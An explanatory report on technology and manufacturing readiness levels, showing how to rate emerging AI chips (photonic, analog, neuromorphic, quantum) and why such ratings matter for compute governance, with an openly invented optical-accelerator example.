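# Technology and manufacturing readiness levels for new computing hardware, and their use in AI governance

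## Readiness scales and the new kinds of computing hardware

A technology readiness level, or TRL, is a score from 1 to 9 for how far engineers have demonstrated a technology. Level 1 means they have observed a basic principle, and level 9 means the finished system has worked in actual operation. NASA devised the scale for spacecraft. Companies, research funders and defence ministries have since applied it to many other technologies, including computers that calculate with light, analog currents, electrical spikes or quantum states.

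Suppose a company tells a policymaker that its light-based AI chip is "at TRL 6", and the policymaker has to decide whether a rule about AI chips should cover such hardware. At face value, the rating means that a prototype has worked under test conditions that reproduce the most important stresses of its intended job. It doesn't indicate when the chip will be ready for use, whether a factory could make ten thousand copies, or what the intended job is. One chip can deserve two scores, because it can be well along for recognising objects in camera images and hardly started on training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

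### Where the scale came from

Héder (2017), in *From NASA to EU*, traces the idea of technology readiness levels to 1969, when NASA was planning space stations to follow the Apollo programme. Flight crews already held a readiness review before each launch, and planners proposed a similar review of whether the technology for a future vehicle was ready. Stanley Sadin, a NASA researcher, drew up the first scale, with seven levels, in 1974, but the levels were not formally defined until 1989, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. The definitions appeared in a paper by Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen on how the agency should run its technology programmes.

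The readiness scale addressed a problem at NASA, where missions too often failed to take up the new devices that research projects produced. According to Héder, managers compared the successful transfers with the failed ones and found that the successful projects had brought their devices close to flight readiness. A shared scale would let researchers and mission planners mean the same thing by "ready". The level required depended on the type of component. Electronic circuits could join a mission at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, while propulsion systems needed level 6 and preferably 7. Most later users of the scale dropped this distinction between components.

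By 1991 NASA was using nine levels. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, a short white paper by the NASA manager who had added the top two, gave each level an example and a rough cost. In plain words, the levels are these:

| TRL | What has happened | Mankins's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported a basic principle | Measuring how the strength of a new fibre changes with temperature |
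| 2 | Someone has worked out an application, with no experiment yet to support it | Proposing thin-film devices that use a newly found superconductor |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory experiments show that the critical function works | Bringing hydrogen, in a laboratory, to the state that a new kind of propulsion needs |
| 4 | The basic parts work together on a laboratory bench | Running a new flight-control method on bench equipment with simulated inputs |
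| 5 | A component works, among realistic supporting parts, in a relevant environment | Building a new solar-cell material into an array and testing it in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
| 6 | A representative prototype of a system or subsystem works in a relevant environment | Flying a small working model of a liquid-droplet radiator on the Space Shuttle |
| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale works in the operational environment | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as a forerunner of later small rovers |
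| 8 | The final system is complete and has passed its qualification tests | Loading and testing new control software on the Hubble telescope in orbit |
| 9 | The final system has done its real job successfully | Using a new AI tool in a working mission control room |

The readiness scale depends heavily on what "environment" means. An operational environment is the real setting in which a technology will be used, while a relevant environment is a test setting that reproduces the most important stresses. Mankins's radiator had to be tested in space because weightlessness, vacuum and temperature together determine whether it works. His definition of level 7 explicitly mentioned space. *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016) reproduces NASA's 2013 wording, which instead uses "operational environment", a term that could also cover a data centre.

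Costs also matter to policymakers. Mankins expected levels 4 and 5 each to cost several times as much as the level before, and level 8 usually to cost the most. Héder cites a Boeing scientist's 2008 review in which most projects reached TRL 6 before the company had committed a tenth of the total funds. Aerospace spending may be a poor guide to chips, but a prototype at TRL 6 can look nearly finished when most of the money has yet to be spent.

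### From spacecraft to weapons to European research grants

The scale spread beyond NASA because American weapons programmes were running late. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, applied the scale to a set of these programmes and found that some had taken on technologies as immature as TRL 2. GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) recommended that the Defense Department adopt TRLs or something similar, and bring key technologies to about TRL 7 before committing to a weapon's cost and schedule. A Pentagon memorandum endorsed the scale for new programmes in 2001, according to Townes's *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*.

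Some evidence supports the advice. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, cite a study of 62 Defense Department programmes. Programmes whose technologies had reached TRL 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget, while those with less mature technologies averaged 32% growth in development cost and a 20-month delay. Easier projects may reach TRL 7 sooner, so maturity may not explain the whole gap. Townes also found no indication that anyone had ever established the scale's validity and reliability, for example by checking whether different raters give the same technology the same score.

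GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) puts the handover from research to product development at TRL 6 at the earliest, and preferably TRL 7. By that standard, the light-based chip's rating of TRL 6 means that a company could begin designing a product around the technology, at some risk. The rating may also cover only part of the system. Olechowski and colleagues point out that users of the scale rate components one by one, and that problems often arise where the components connect. An optical multiplier might well merit a 6 while the lasers, memory and software around it are less mature.

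The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted the scale in the mid-2000s. In 2011, an expert group of representatives from large industries recommended it for all EU research and development, and the Horizon 2020 funding programme put it into practice from 2014. Héder criticises this step because the European Commission extended the scale to every field without the field-by-field guides that NASA and the Pentagon had relied on. The EU also changed the wording for what it calls key enabling technologies, which include photonics and semiconductors. For these, TRL 6 requires a demonstration in an "industrially relevant environment", and TRL 9 can mean competitive manufacturing. A European photonics project and an American one could therefore both report TRL 6 after meeting different tests. EURAXESS, an EU information service for researchers, adds that project teams declare their own levels.

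A further problem is that the operating conditions of information technology keep changing. Héder gives the example of SHA-1, a method for fingerprinting digital messages. When it came out in the 1990s, even wealthy states could not forge a fingerprint, but by 2015 it could be done on rented computers for around $100,000. SHA-1 had earned TRL 9 and then became obsolete without changing. Héder concludes that a rating in this field must state at least the environment and the date. The problem is worse for AI chips, because the models they must run change from year to year.

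Technology readiness levels (TRLs) do not cover mass production. NASA may build only one spacecraft of a kind, but the Pentagon buys in quantity. GAO's *DOD Can Achieve Better Outcomes* (2010) found that Pentagon programmes had entered production with unsolved manufacturing problems, and that costs then grew by billions of dollars. To catch such problems earlier, a joint group from the Pentagon and industry began work in 2004 on manufacturing readiness levels (MRLs), which the Pentagon introduced in May 2005. MRLs run from 1 to 10, roughly correspond to the TRLs, and end at full-rate production. AI developers also buy in quantity, because training a frontier model takes thousands of AI accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks). A laboratory that can make one superb chip may therefore still be unable to supply them.

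### Four kinds of hardware

Most of that arithmetic multiplies a list of inputs by a table of learned weights. Each output is a weighted sum, yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ, and a large model computes billions of these products for every word it generates. Today's accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), do this digitally, and they spend much of their time and energy moving weights between memory and the circuits that multiply. Three of the four families below aim to reduce that time and energy, while the fourth, quantum computing, is a different kind of machine.

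**Photonic computing** uses light to do multiplication. Narrow channels on the chip (waveguides) carry laser beams whose strength encodes the inputs. In a common design, the beams pass through interferometers, each of which splits the light over two paths, delays one path by an adjustable amount and recombines them. The waves then reinforce or cancel each other, so the delay sets the fraction of light that leaves by each exit, and that fraction serves as a weight. A mesh of interferometers can apply a whole table of weights (a matrix) in the time light takes to cross the chip. Light is poorly suited to storing numbers and to the nonlinear steps between a network's layers, so electronics usually handle both, and converting signals back and forth offsets some of the savings. These chips are most likely to be used for large matrix multiplications, first in inference (running a trained model)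 and possibly later in training. Optical links that only carry data between ordinary chips are a separate product, and their maturity is not evidence that photonic computing is mature.

**Analog in-memory computing** uses electrical current to calculate weighted sums in the memory that stores the weights. Each weight is the conductance G of a memory cell in a grid, and the inputs are voltages V applied along one side. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to G times V. The currents that meet on a shared wire add up, so the wire's total current is the weighted sum Iᵢ = Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ Vⱼ. The result is less precise because cells vary, drift and pick up noise. Converters must also translate between analog and digital signals at the edges of the grid. The method suits inference, where the weights stay fixed, better than training, which needs many small, exact changes to the cells.

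**Neuromorphic computing** uses chips that borrow ideas from the brain. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) describes these chips as keeping memory and computation together and running without a common clock. Artificial neurons send brief pulses, or spikes, whose rate and timing carry the information. A circuit works only when a spike arrives, so energy use depends on the number of spikes. This suits workloads in which little happens most of the time, such as processing the output of a camera that registers only changes in a scene, or checking for an irregular heartbeat on a wearable monitor. Some of these chips can also adjust their own connections while in use. The label is loose enough that the paper includes IBM's NorthPole chip, which has run an ordinary language model of 3 billion parameters.

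**Quantum computing** uses qubits, which may be superconducting circuits, single trapped atoms or other systems small and isolated enough to show quantum behaviour. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, known as amplitudes, and one operation can change all of them together, but a measurement returns only n ordinary bits. A quantum algorithm must therefore make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before the measurement, and mathematicians know how to do this only for certain problems. Qubits also make frequent errors, and correcting them can take many physical qubits for each reliable one. In AI, quantum computers might be used for narrow subroutines, such as some kinds of optimisation, sampling and linear algebra, or for simulating molecules to produce training data. Wholesale replacement of GPUs is the least plausible use, because loading a large ordinary dataset into a quantum machine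 can take more time than the algorithm saves.

### Why AI governance needs forecasts of new hardware

Several governments try to steer AI through the hardware that trains and runs it, an approach known as compute governance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for this approach. Authorities can detect large training runs, because these need buildings full of machines that use a lot of power. They can restrict access to advanced chips through export controls and licences. They can also measure computation by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a digital chip. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the supply chain has few suppliers. These reasons all apply to digital accelerators, and a different kind of hardware could weaken each one to a different degree.

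The most direct challenge has been to how compute is counted. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes a threshold measured in floating-point operations. Kashif and colleagues argue that such thresholds are inapplicable to neuromorphic chips, whose activity consists of spikes. Their objection to the unit is reasonable, but their evidence that powerful systems could escape the thresholds is weaker, since it rests on NorthPole running a fairly small model that others had already trained. That model was also a standard transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with its numbers cut to four bits, so an auditor could work out an equivalent count. An auditor could do the same for photonic and analog chips whenever they perform a known matrix multiplication. An equivalent count would be much harder to work out for a spiking network that keeps learning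 after deployment.

Methods for detecting AI training depend on how today's hardware behaves. Ansari reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and the load on accelerator cores. That figure applies to cooperative cloud providers, and nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work. A photonic or neuromorphic cluster would give off different signals, and if it also used far less electricity, it might not stand out at all.

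US export controls cover fast chips and the most advanced machines for making them. The Chip Security Act, which was still going through Congress in April 2026, aims to stop the smuggling of American chips to rivals such as China (Chatham House, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). Neither would restrict a new type of chip that a Chinese foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, could produce on older equipment. Photonic circuits might be made this way, because their waveguides are hundreds of nanometres wide and do not need the newest machines. The memory and digital electronics around them still benefit from advanced factories, so photonic hardware would only partly escape the controls.

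The controls may speed up the search for alternatives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that each added restriction gives rival countries more reason to build their own computing ecosystems. The size of this effect is disputed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the counterargument that China was working towards independence in chips long before the controls of October 2022.

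Regulators have to plan ahead because their tools take years to build. One proposal would put a tamper-resistant meter on every AI accelerator to count its operations. Ansari places this at the equivalent of TRL 2 to 3, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 more years before enough chips carry the meter. If work began at the end of 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If photonic or analog accelerators were training frontier models by then, meters designed for GPUs would miss a growing share of the computation. But if such chips were still used only in cameras and sensors, rules written to cover them would mostly burden people whose work doesn't pose the risks of frontier training.

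## Assigning a technology readiness level to an AI chip

In a readiness assessment, a team collects evidence about a technology and assigns it a level. GAO divides the process into five steps: plan the assessment and pick a team, identify the critical technologies, rate each one against evidence, write a report, and use the findings to make a decision. More than 180 experts helped develop these steps between 2013 and 2019. GAO's case studies concern weapons, satellites and coal plants, so the steps have to be adapted somewhat for an AI chip.

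The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) adopts GAO's five steps and lists the evidence to look for at each level. An updated edition appeared in February 2025, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAF Modernization Process Model v16.5* now includes it. The nine levels seem unchanged. MITRE's *An Actionable Framework for Transitioning Technology to the Warfighter* (2026), a toolkit from a research organisation that works for the US government, links to the 2025 edition and defines the levels in almost the same words as the 2023 guidebook. TRL 6 should therefore mean the same thing in a 2026 assessment as in one from 2023.

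### The rated use comes before the number

Before judging any test, the team has to define the rated use, the specific job for which it is rating the hardware. GAO accepts that a young technology may have several possible uses, and that assessing it for all of them may be infeasible. At the lowest levels, a physicist can measure how well a waveguide splits light without knowing how the chip will be used. Beyond those levels, a team needs to know the system and surroundings in which the technology will work so that it can judge whether a test environment is realistic.

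The Department of Defense gives an example from computing hardware: displays that project an image straight onto the retina. The technology reached TRL 6 after the military tested several of these displays, including one for commanders of armoured vehicles and one for helicopter pilots. For TRL 7, the Department requires a test under the conditions infantry soldiers would face, carrying the display on foot through combat and bad weather.

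Uses of AI chips differ even more than that. In edge inference, a trained model runs on the device that collects the data, so the operational environment may be one battery-powered camera on a pole. The chip runs a small, fixed model repeatedly, and the main threats to its operation are summer heat, winter cold and a fading battery. Heat is a particular problem for a photonic chip because it changes how fast light travels through the waveguides, which shifts the weights. Running a few dozen prototypes on poles for a year would be a thorough test.

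For frontier training, the operational environment is thousands of linked chips that run for weeks with a full software stack: compiler, numerical libraries, networking and the programs that schedule the work. If a chip fails on average once in five years (about 43,800 hours), the owner of a camera with one such chip may never notice a failure. A cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every 4.4 hours, or roughly 150 in a four-week run. Each time, the software has to detect the fault, bring in a spare and resume from a saved copy of the model. If an optical chip needed an hour of recalibration after every restart, and the other chips had to wait for it, the cluster would lose nearly a fifth of its time.

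For information technology, GAO divides the environment into four parts. The physical environment includes heat, power and network equipment, and the logical environment covers operating systems, communication protocols and other programs. The data environment consists of data formats, data rates and delays, and the security environment consists of firewalls, attackers and their methods. An assessor of the camera chip can concentrate on physical conditions, but an assessor of a training cluster has to consider all four parts.

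Each critical technology also needs its own relevant environment, which GAO derives from whatever in the operational environment puts that technology at risk. In a Department of Defense example, a test from a tower overlooking a target may be enough for a missile sensor to reach TRL 5 if motion doesn't affect the sensor, but otherwise an aircraft or missile may have to carry it in flight. By the same reasoning, a bench at a steady room temperature could be suitable for testing a chip's compiler but not its optics.

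This creates a practical problem for frontier training, because no company will build a 10,000-chip cluster just to find out whether its prototype is at TRL 6. The Department of Defense allows a team to test the technology across the full range of intended uses, or to test only the most important ones and extend the result with accepted methods of analysis. Engineers can use years of operating records to predict how a large GPU cluster will behave. They have much less data on optical chips, so extrapolating from 64 of them to 10,000 is less reliable.

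### Planning the assessment and choosing the team

The plan states what the assessment is for, who will receive it, which definitions of the levels apply, and what will count as evidence. GAO suggests that the team agree in advance on details such as how many tests it needs, whether its members must watch them in person, and how it will record disagreements. Doing so makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result.

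GAO recommends a team of three to five experts with experience in judging maturity. For an optical AI chip, that might mean a photonics engineer, an analog circuit designer, a compiler writer and someone who has run large AI workloads. The last two would be easy to leave out by mistake, because what is new about such a chip is its optics. When the assessment will inform a major decision, the experts should come from outside the project. GAO proposes recruiting them from independent laboratories, universities and among retired experts. In a small field, most qualified people may work for the company, its investors or its competitors. A separate review board can then check the team's methods and conclusions.

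Independent assessment matters because developers have reasons to be optimistic. GAO warns that contractors may overstate maturity, especially before they win a contract, and a chip start-up raising its next round of funding has much the same incentive. GAO also describes a lighter kind of assessment, in which project staff rate their own technology to track progress and find gaps. This is cheap and useful for managing a project, but a government shouldn't treat the result as an independent assessment.

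### Identifying the critical technologies

A critical technology is a new or newly applied component that the system needs to meet its purpose. To find candidates, a team usually starts from a breakdown of the product into its parts. The team then answers two lists of questions from GAO about each part. Six questions are technical, such as whether the part is new, whether engineers have modified it, and whether it could interact badly with the parts around it. The other five concern the project, such as whether the part directly affects a required function and whether a poor understanding of it could raise costs or delay the product. A part becomes a candidate if the answer to at least one question on each list is yes.

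People most often overlook critical technologies because they are familiar with them. In 2002 GAO found that the US Army had overestimated the maturity of the Crusader, a planned artillery system. The Army had failed to identify all the critical technologies, partly because it had worked with some of them for years. In 2015 the Navy similarly left several technologies off its list for the Columbia-class submarines, which understated the risks of a programme expected to cost $126 billion.

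An AI chip company could easily repeat the Army's error with its own compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip. Engineers have been writing compilers since the 1950s, but one for an optical chip has to divide the model between optical and electronic parts, keep every number within the range that the light can represent, and correct for devices that drift. The Department of Defense treats software as a separate critical technology when the project is developing it and the software is itself a reason for concern, and this compiler would meet both conditions.

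GAO sets no limit on the number of critical technologies. Listing too many can draw money and attention away from the parts that most need work, but a team that lists too few can overlook the part that makes the project fail. The team should write down why it left out each of the other technologies, so that a later reader can challenge the choice.

### What evidence each level requires

Next, the team rates each critical technology. The Department of Defense publishes separate criteria for hardware and software, and an AI accelerator has to satisfy both. For software, TRL 5 requires a detailed architecture that shows every component affecting the critical element. TRL 6 requires results on realistic problems at full scale. At TRL 7 the software must perform acceptably under real loads, with real users, security demands and network delays. Translated into tests of AI accelerators, the criteria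 come out roughly like this:

| TRL | Edge inference in a camera | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Measurements of single devices match the predicted output and error | The same, plus an analysis showing that the errors are small enough for training to succeed |
| 4 | A small array multiplies matrices on a laboratory bench | A small array also computes the weight changes for a small network |
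| 5 | A packaged chip, with realistic memory and converters, runs parts of the intended model across the camera's temperature range | Several linked, packaged chips train a small model with realistic software |
| 6 | A prototype board runs the full model in a climate chamber at a stated accuracy, speed and power | A rack of prototypes trains a full model from start to finish and matches the accuracy of a digital run |
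| 7 | Prototype cameras work outdoors on battery power | A cluster at or near full scale trains for weeks in a working data centre, through failures and restarts |
| 8 | The final product passes its qualification tests | The final cluster, including its software, passes its qualification tests |
| 9 | Customers' cameras do their job in normal service | A developer trains a frontier model on the cluster and puts the model to use |

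Inference in a data centre falls between these two uses. A prototype server that runs a full model under realistic conditions would support TRL 6, and a prototype rack that answers live user requests would support TRL 7.

An analog or optical chip can run a model quickly but get slightly wrong answers, so evidence that it meets TRL 6 "at a stated accuracy" should include the same model's score on a digital chip with the same test data. The choice of model also matters, because a network that recognises handwritten digits tolerates errors that would ruin a large language model. A power figure should include the lasers, converters and cooling, since a developer can make the optical part look very efficient by leaving them out.

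GAO asks for a successful test to be repeated, with consistent results, enough times to be statistically meaningful. A result from the best chip on a wafer would therefore need support from ordinary chips. The assessors should interview the people who ran the tests, but the assessors themselves decide whether the test environment was acceptable, even if the project's manager chose a different one. At TRL 5 and above, the file should describe how the test conditions differed from real use and what went wrong.

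After reviewing the evidence, the team can agree on a level, ask for more information, or conclude that it can't assign a level. GAO describes the last outcome as unusual, but it could happen more often with commercial AI chips, whose makers may publish speed and energy figures while keeping the test conditions secret.

Some organisations use a TRL calculator, which works out the level from answers to a standard set of questions. Supporters told GAO that this makes ratings more repeatable, but critics worry that it encourages people to follow the checklist at the expense of judgement. A calculator probably suits a company tracking its own progress better than an outside team assessing an unfamiliar kind of chip.

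### A worked example: an optical accelerator

Suppose the company that advertised its light-based chip as "at TRL 6" agrees to an assessment. The chip is an optical matrix-multiplication accelerator, and the team fixes the rated use as running a large language model for customers in a data centre. It picks five components to rate. The details are invented:

| Component | TRL | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
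| Optical core | 5 | A packaged chip multiplies matrices of the required size at server temperatures, with realistic parts around it |
| Laser | 8 | The final version has passed its tests for power, stability and lifetime in a server |
| Converters (between analog and digital signals) | 8 | The final version has passed its tests for speed and precision |
| Memory link | 9 | Ordinary AI accelerators already use the same link in data centres |
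| Compiler | 4 | It translates the full model, but its instructions have run only on a simulated optical core |

Under GAO's rule, a group of critical technologies gets the lowest level of any technology in it, so the accelerator gets a 4. The chip can't serve customers until the compiler works, however mature the laser is. Averaging the five scores would give (5 + 8 + 8 + 9 + 4) / 5 = 6.8, which would overstate the chip's readiness even if rounded down to 6.

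Averaging has a deeper flaw, because it treats every step between TRLs as the same size. TRLs are ordinal, so they show which level is higher but not how far apart the levels are. GAO notes that moving from TRL 3 to 4 may take a different amount of effort from moving from 6 to 7.

The assumption can change which of two chips looks more mature. A rival accelerator whose components score 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7 would average 6.6, slightly behind the optical chip's 6.8. But if the step from level 5 to level 6, which the Department of Defense calls a major one, counted as two points, every score of 6 or more would rise by one. The rival would then average 7.6 and the optical chip 7.4. Comparing the lowest scores avoids this problem, because the rival's weakest component is ahead of the optical chip's under any numbering that keeps the levels in order.

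Unlike the lowest score, an average also depends on how many mature parts the team decides to list. Adding a standard power supply at TRL 9 would raise the optical chip's average from 6.8 to about 7.2. The team could also reasonably leave out the memory link, since it is a standard product in its normal use, and that would lower the average to 6.25.

The weakest-link rule loses information. It gives the same score of 4 to a chip with one immature component and a chip with five, though they would need very different amounts of work. A good assessment therefore includes every component's score along with the lowest.

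### Connections between components

Component scores don't cover the connections between the parts. In this example, the laser might heat the optical core, or the converters might add noise that the compiler's corrections aren't designed to handle. In 2006, Brian Sauser and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a system readiness level (SRL) to account for such problems. It combines the TRL of each component with an integration readiness level (IRL) for each connection between two components.

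Integration readiness levels (IRLs) run from 0, where nobody has planned a connection between two components, to 9, where the connection is proven in real operation. At IRL 3, engineers have worked out the interface in detail. At IRL 4, they have shown in a laboratory that the components work together, and at IRL 5, they have shown this in a relevant environment. IRL 7 requires an integrated prototype in a real or simulated operational environment.

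To calculate the SRL, an assessor first divides every TRL and IRL by 9, so that they run from 0 to 1. The score for component i is then:

SRLᵢ = (1 / mᵢ) × Σⱼ (IRLᵢⱼ / 9) × (TRLⱼ / 9)

Here j runs over all components, including i, and mᵢ is the number of components i connects to, counting itself. By convention, a component's connection to itself has an IRL of 9. Components with no connection to i add nothing to the sum. The SRL of the whole system is the unweighted average of the component scores, and it reaches 1 only if every component and every connection is at level 9.

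Suppose the optical accelerator has four connections: laser to core at IRL 5, core to converters at IRL 5, converters to memory link at IRL 7, and compiler to core at IRL 3. The compiler's score is half of (9/9 × 4/9 + 3/9 × 5/9), or 0.31. The same calculation gives 0.42 for the optical core, 0.60 for the laser, 0.66 for the converters and 0.85 for the memory link. The whole system scores 0.57.

The formula looks more rigorous than it is. Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, complains that major weapons programmes had begun to use it without enough scrutiny of its mathematics. Multiplying TRLs by IRLs treats both as measured quantities, which is the same error as averaging levels. For instance, a connection at level 4 to a component at level 9 contributes as much as a connection at level 9 to a component at level 4, but the scales give no reason to treat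 the two as equivalent.

Slides by Kujawski show how odd the results can be. In a system of three components with TRLs of 9, 6 and 6, the third component scores 0.59 when it has no connection to the first. Adding a fully mature connection between them raises its score to 0.73, even though the component itself hasn't improved. That is higher than its TRL divided by 9, which is 0.67, so the component looks more ready as part of the system than it does alone.

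The same thing can happen to the optical accelerator. If its engineers add a connection between the compiler and the memory link, and the team rates that connection at IRL 9, the scores change as follows:

| Component | TRL divided by 9 | SRL before | SRL after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical core | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Laser | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Converters | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Memory link | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
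| Compiler | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Whole system | | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The compiler now scores higher than the optical core only because it gained a connection to a mature component. An IRL of 9 is generous for software at this stage, but the compiler would still score higher, by a smaller margin, with an IRL of 7.

Supporters of the SRL had offered a reply before Kujawski's 2013 paper. *System Readiness Level Update* (Forbes, 2009) presents the scores as an aid to decisions, since they show which technologies and connections are lagging and so where to work next. On this view, a component's score describes its place in the system and need not stay below the component's own TRL. That is a fair answer to the complaint about the 0.73, but it doesn't make the method a reliable guide to priorities. In the optical example, the new connection would move the compiler from last place to second-last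 and send the engineers to work on the core, even though the compiler is still the least mature component.

GAO is more favourable. It reports that several programmes have used a later version of the method successfully, but notes that the method has a much shorter record than ordinary assessments. For an AI chip, it is probably worth listing the IRLs but not applying the formula. The most useful fact in the optical example is the IRL of 3 between the compiler and the core, because it means that they have never run together. TRL 4 requires the basic parts to work together, so a strict assessor would rate the complete accelerator at TRL 3 and treat the 4 from the weakest-link rule as an upper limit.

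### Writing the report and using it

The report rates each critical technology and gives precise references to the tests behind each rating. GAO says that vague mentions of test results are not sufficient. The project's managers check the facts and respond in writing. If they disagree with a rating, they have to supply evidence, and the report includes both sides. In the optical example, the company might object that its simulator predicts the core's behaviour almost perfectly. A reader could then judge that objection by the simulator's record.

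The headline rating should include the environment and the date, as Héder recommends, and should also name the component that limits the rating. For this chip, the team could write: "TRL 4 at most for language-model inference in a data centre, limited by the compiler, which has not yet run on the optical hardware; assessed in December 2026." Experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how quickly the technology changes.

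A readiness rating can have legal force in American weapons programmes. A major programme can't enter full development until an official certifies that its technology has worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to TRL 6. The official can waive this requirement if it would harm critical national security objectives, but must explain the waiver to Congress in writing. An assessment of a commercial AI chip has no such consequence unless a government or an investor attaches one.

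When a technology falls short, GAO suggests several responses. A project can switch to a more mature alternative. The Navy prepared for this with its P-8A patrol aircraft, which entered development with four immature critical technologies and a mature backup for each. A project can also relax its requirements. For example, the optical chip's makers might write the instructions for one popular model by hand and do without a general compiler for now. Once that code had run on the real hardware, the lowest score could rise to 5, the level of the optical core, but only for the narrower use of running that one model. Anyone comparing the new rating with the old would need to know that the two ratings cover different uses.

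If the project keeps an immature technology, GAO recommends a technology maturation plan. The plan adds to the rating by setting out the tests that would justify each higher level, their cost and schedule, and the results that would lead the project to give up. Simply hoping that the technology will mature can be expensive. The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme still had critical technologies at low TRLs after nearly five years and $12 billion of development.

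A high TRL doesn't guarantee adoption. MITRE summarizes this as "Demo-able ≠ Deployable", and its toolkit for defence projects separately rates manufacturing, buyers' commitment, funded demand and users' willingness to adopt the technology.

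## Assigning a manufacturing readiness level to an AI chip

A company can bring an optical accelerator to a high TRL with a few dozen chips that its engineers chose from a larger batch and tuned by hand. But the accelerator's manufacturing readiness level (MRL) depends on whether the company can supply thousands of chips that behave alike, on time and at the promised cost.

### The ten levels, translated for chips

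The Pentagon's guide to the scale is the *MRL Deskbook*, which it revised in May 2025. DSIAC's *Defense Systems Digest* (2025), a newsletter from a Pentagon information centre, describes the guide as a set of best practices for the managers and engineers who assess readiness. The names of the levels in MITRE's *TMaF MRL with OE I Critical Activities* (2025) are almost identical to those in GAO's *Best Practices* (2010), the audit that found Pentagon programmes entering production with unsolved manufacturing problems. The right-hand column below roughly translates the levels into the stages that a new AI chip passes through.

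| MRL | What the maker has done | Rough equivalent for an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identified basic manufacturing implications | A study asks whether anyone can make or buy the materials |
| 2 | Identified manufacturing concepts | A paper plan sets out the process steps |
| 3 | Developed a manufacturing proof of concept | A university cleanroom produces single working devices |
| 4 | Shown that it can produce the technology in a laboratory | The cleanroom produces small arrays repeatedly, and the team knows what drives their cost |
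| 5 | Produced prototype components in a production-relevant environment | A foundry makes the chips in a shared prototype run, in which several customers split the cost of a wafer |
| 6 | Produced a prototype system or subsystem in a production-relevant environment | The foundry's design kit (its approved components and layout rules) covers the new devices, and prototype boards combine the chips with lasers, converters and memory |
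| 7 | Produced systems or components in a production-representative environment | The intended foundry and packaging company make nearly final chips with their own staff and tools |
| 8 | Proved the process on a pilot line | The pilot line turns out complete accelerators at a stable yield |
| 9 | Demonstrated low-rate production | The first customers receive accelerators at the target cost |
| 10 | Demonstrated full-rate production | The factory meets volume orders at the required quality, rate and cost |

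Levels 5 to 8 differ mainly in how closely the workplace resembles the final factory. According to the Department of Defense's *Manufacturing Readiness Level Definitions*, a production-relevant environment has some of the staff, tools and materials of a real shop floor. A production-representative environment doesn't rely on a laboratory or its staff. A pilot line has everything needed for low-rate production, including the right lighting and cleanliness.

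A shared wafer run is evidence for MRL 5 at most. It is easy to overrate because the wafer comes from a mature factory, but the customer may receive only a few dozen bare chips, which a graduate student then connects by hand. The run does not show whether anyone can package and test the chips in quantity.

These ratings also involve a good deal of judgement. iNEMI's *Manufacturing Readiness Levels (MRLs)*, a guide from an electronics-industry consortium, describes them as a subjective but expert view of maturity. Like TRLs, MRLs show the order of the levels but not the distance between them, so averaging them isn't meaningful either.

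### The nine risk areas

Assessors assign an MRL by examining nine areas in which manufacturing can go wrong. The Department of Defense's *Manufacturing and Quality Engineering Body of Knowledge (M&Q BoK)* (2025) covers the same nine areas and calls assessment against the MRL criteria the best practice for finding manufacturing risks.

| Risk area | What assessors examine | A question for an optical AI chip |
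|---|---|---|
| Technology and industrial base | Whether suppliers and manufacturing methods exist | Could a second foundry make it? |
| Design | How stable the design is and how easy it is to produce | Is the chip's layout still changing? |
| Cost and funding | Whether the product can meet its target cost, and who pays for the preparation | What does a working chip cost once the rejects are included? |
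| Materials | Availability, suppliers and special handling | Can the laser supplier deliver ten times as many? |
| Process capability and control | Whether each step gives the same result every time | How much does waveguide width vary across a wafer? |
| Quality management | How the maker and its suppliers catch defects | Which test finds a bad chip before packaging? |
| Workforce | Whether enough people have the right skills | How many technicians can align optical fibres? |
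| Facilities | Capacity of buildings, tools and test equipment | How many chips can the optical testers handle in a day? |
| Manufacturing management | Scheduling and planning of materials | Will the lasers arrive when the chips do? |

*DMSMS Considerations and Manufacturing Readiness Levels* (Mandelbaum and Patterson, 2022) divides the nine areas into 22 smaller ones. The criteria form a grid with a row for each smaller area and a column for each of the ten levels, so a full assessment can draw on some 220 sets of criteria. The criteria in each row become more demanding at higher levels. GAO reports that a team has to assess possible suppliers by MRL 3, choose its sources by MRL 5, and have a stable supply chain by MRL 8. For cost, the team sets a target at MRL 4, models the expected cost at MRL 5, and checks the model against real data at MRL 8. Low-rate production has to meet its cost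 target at MRL 9.

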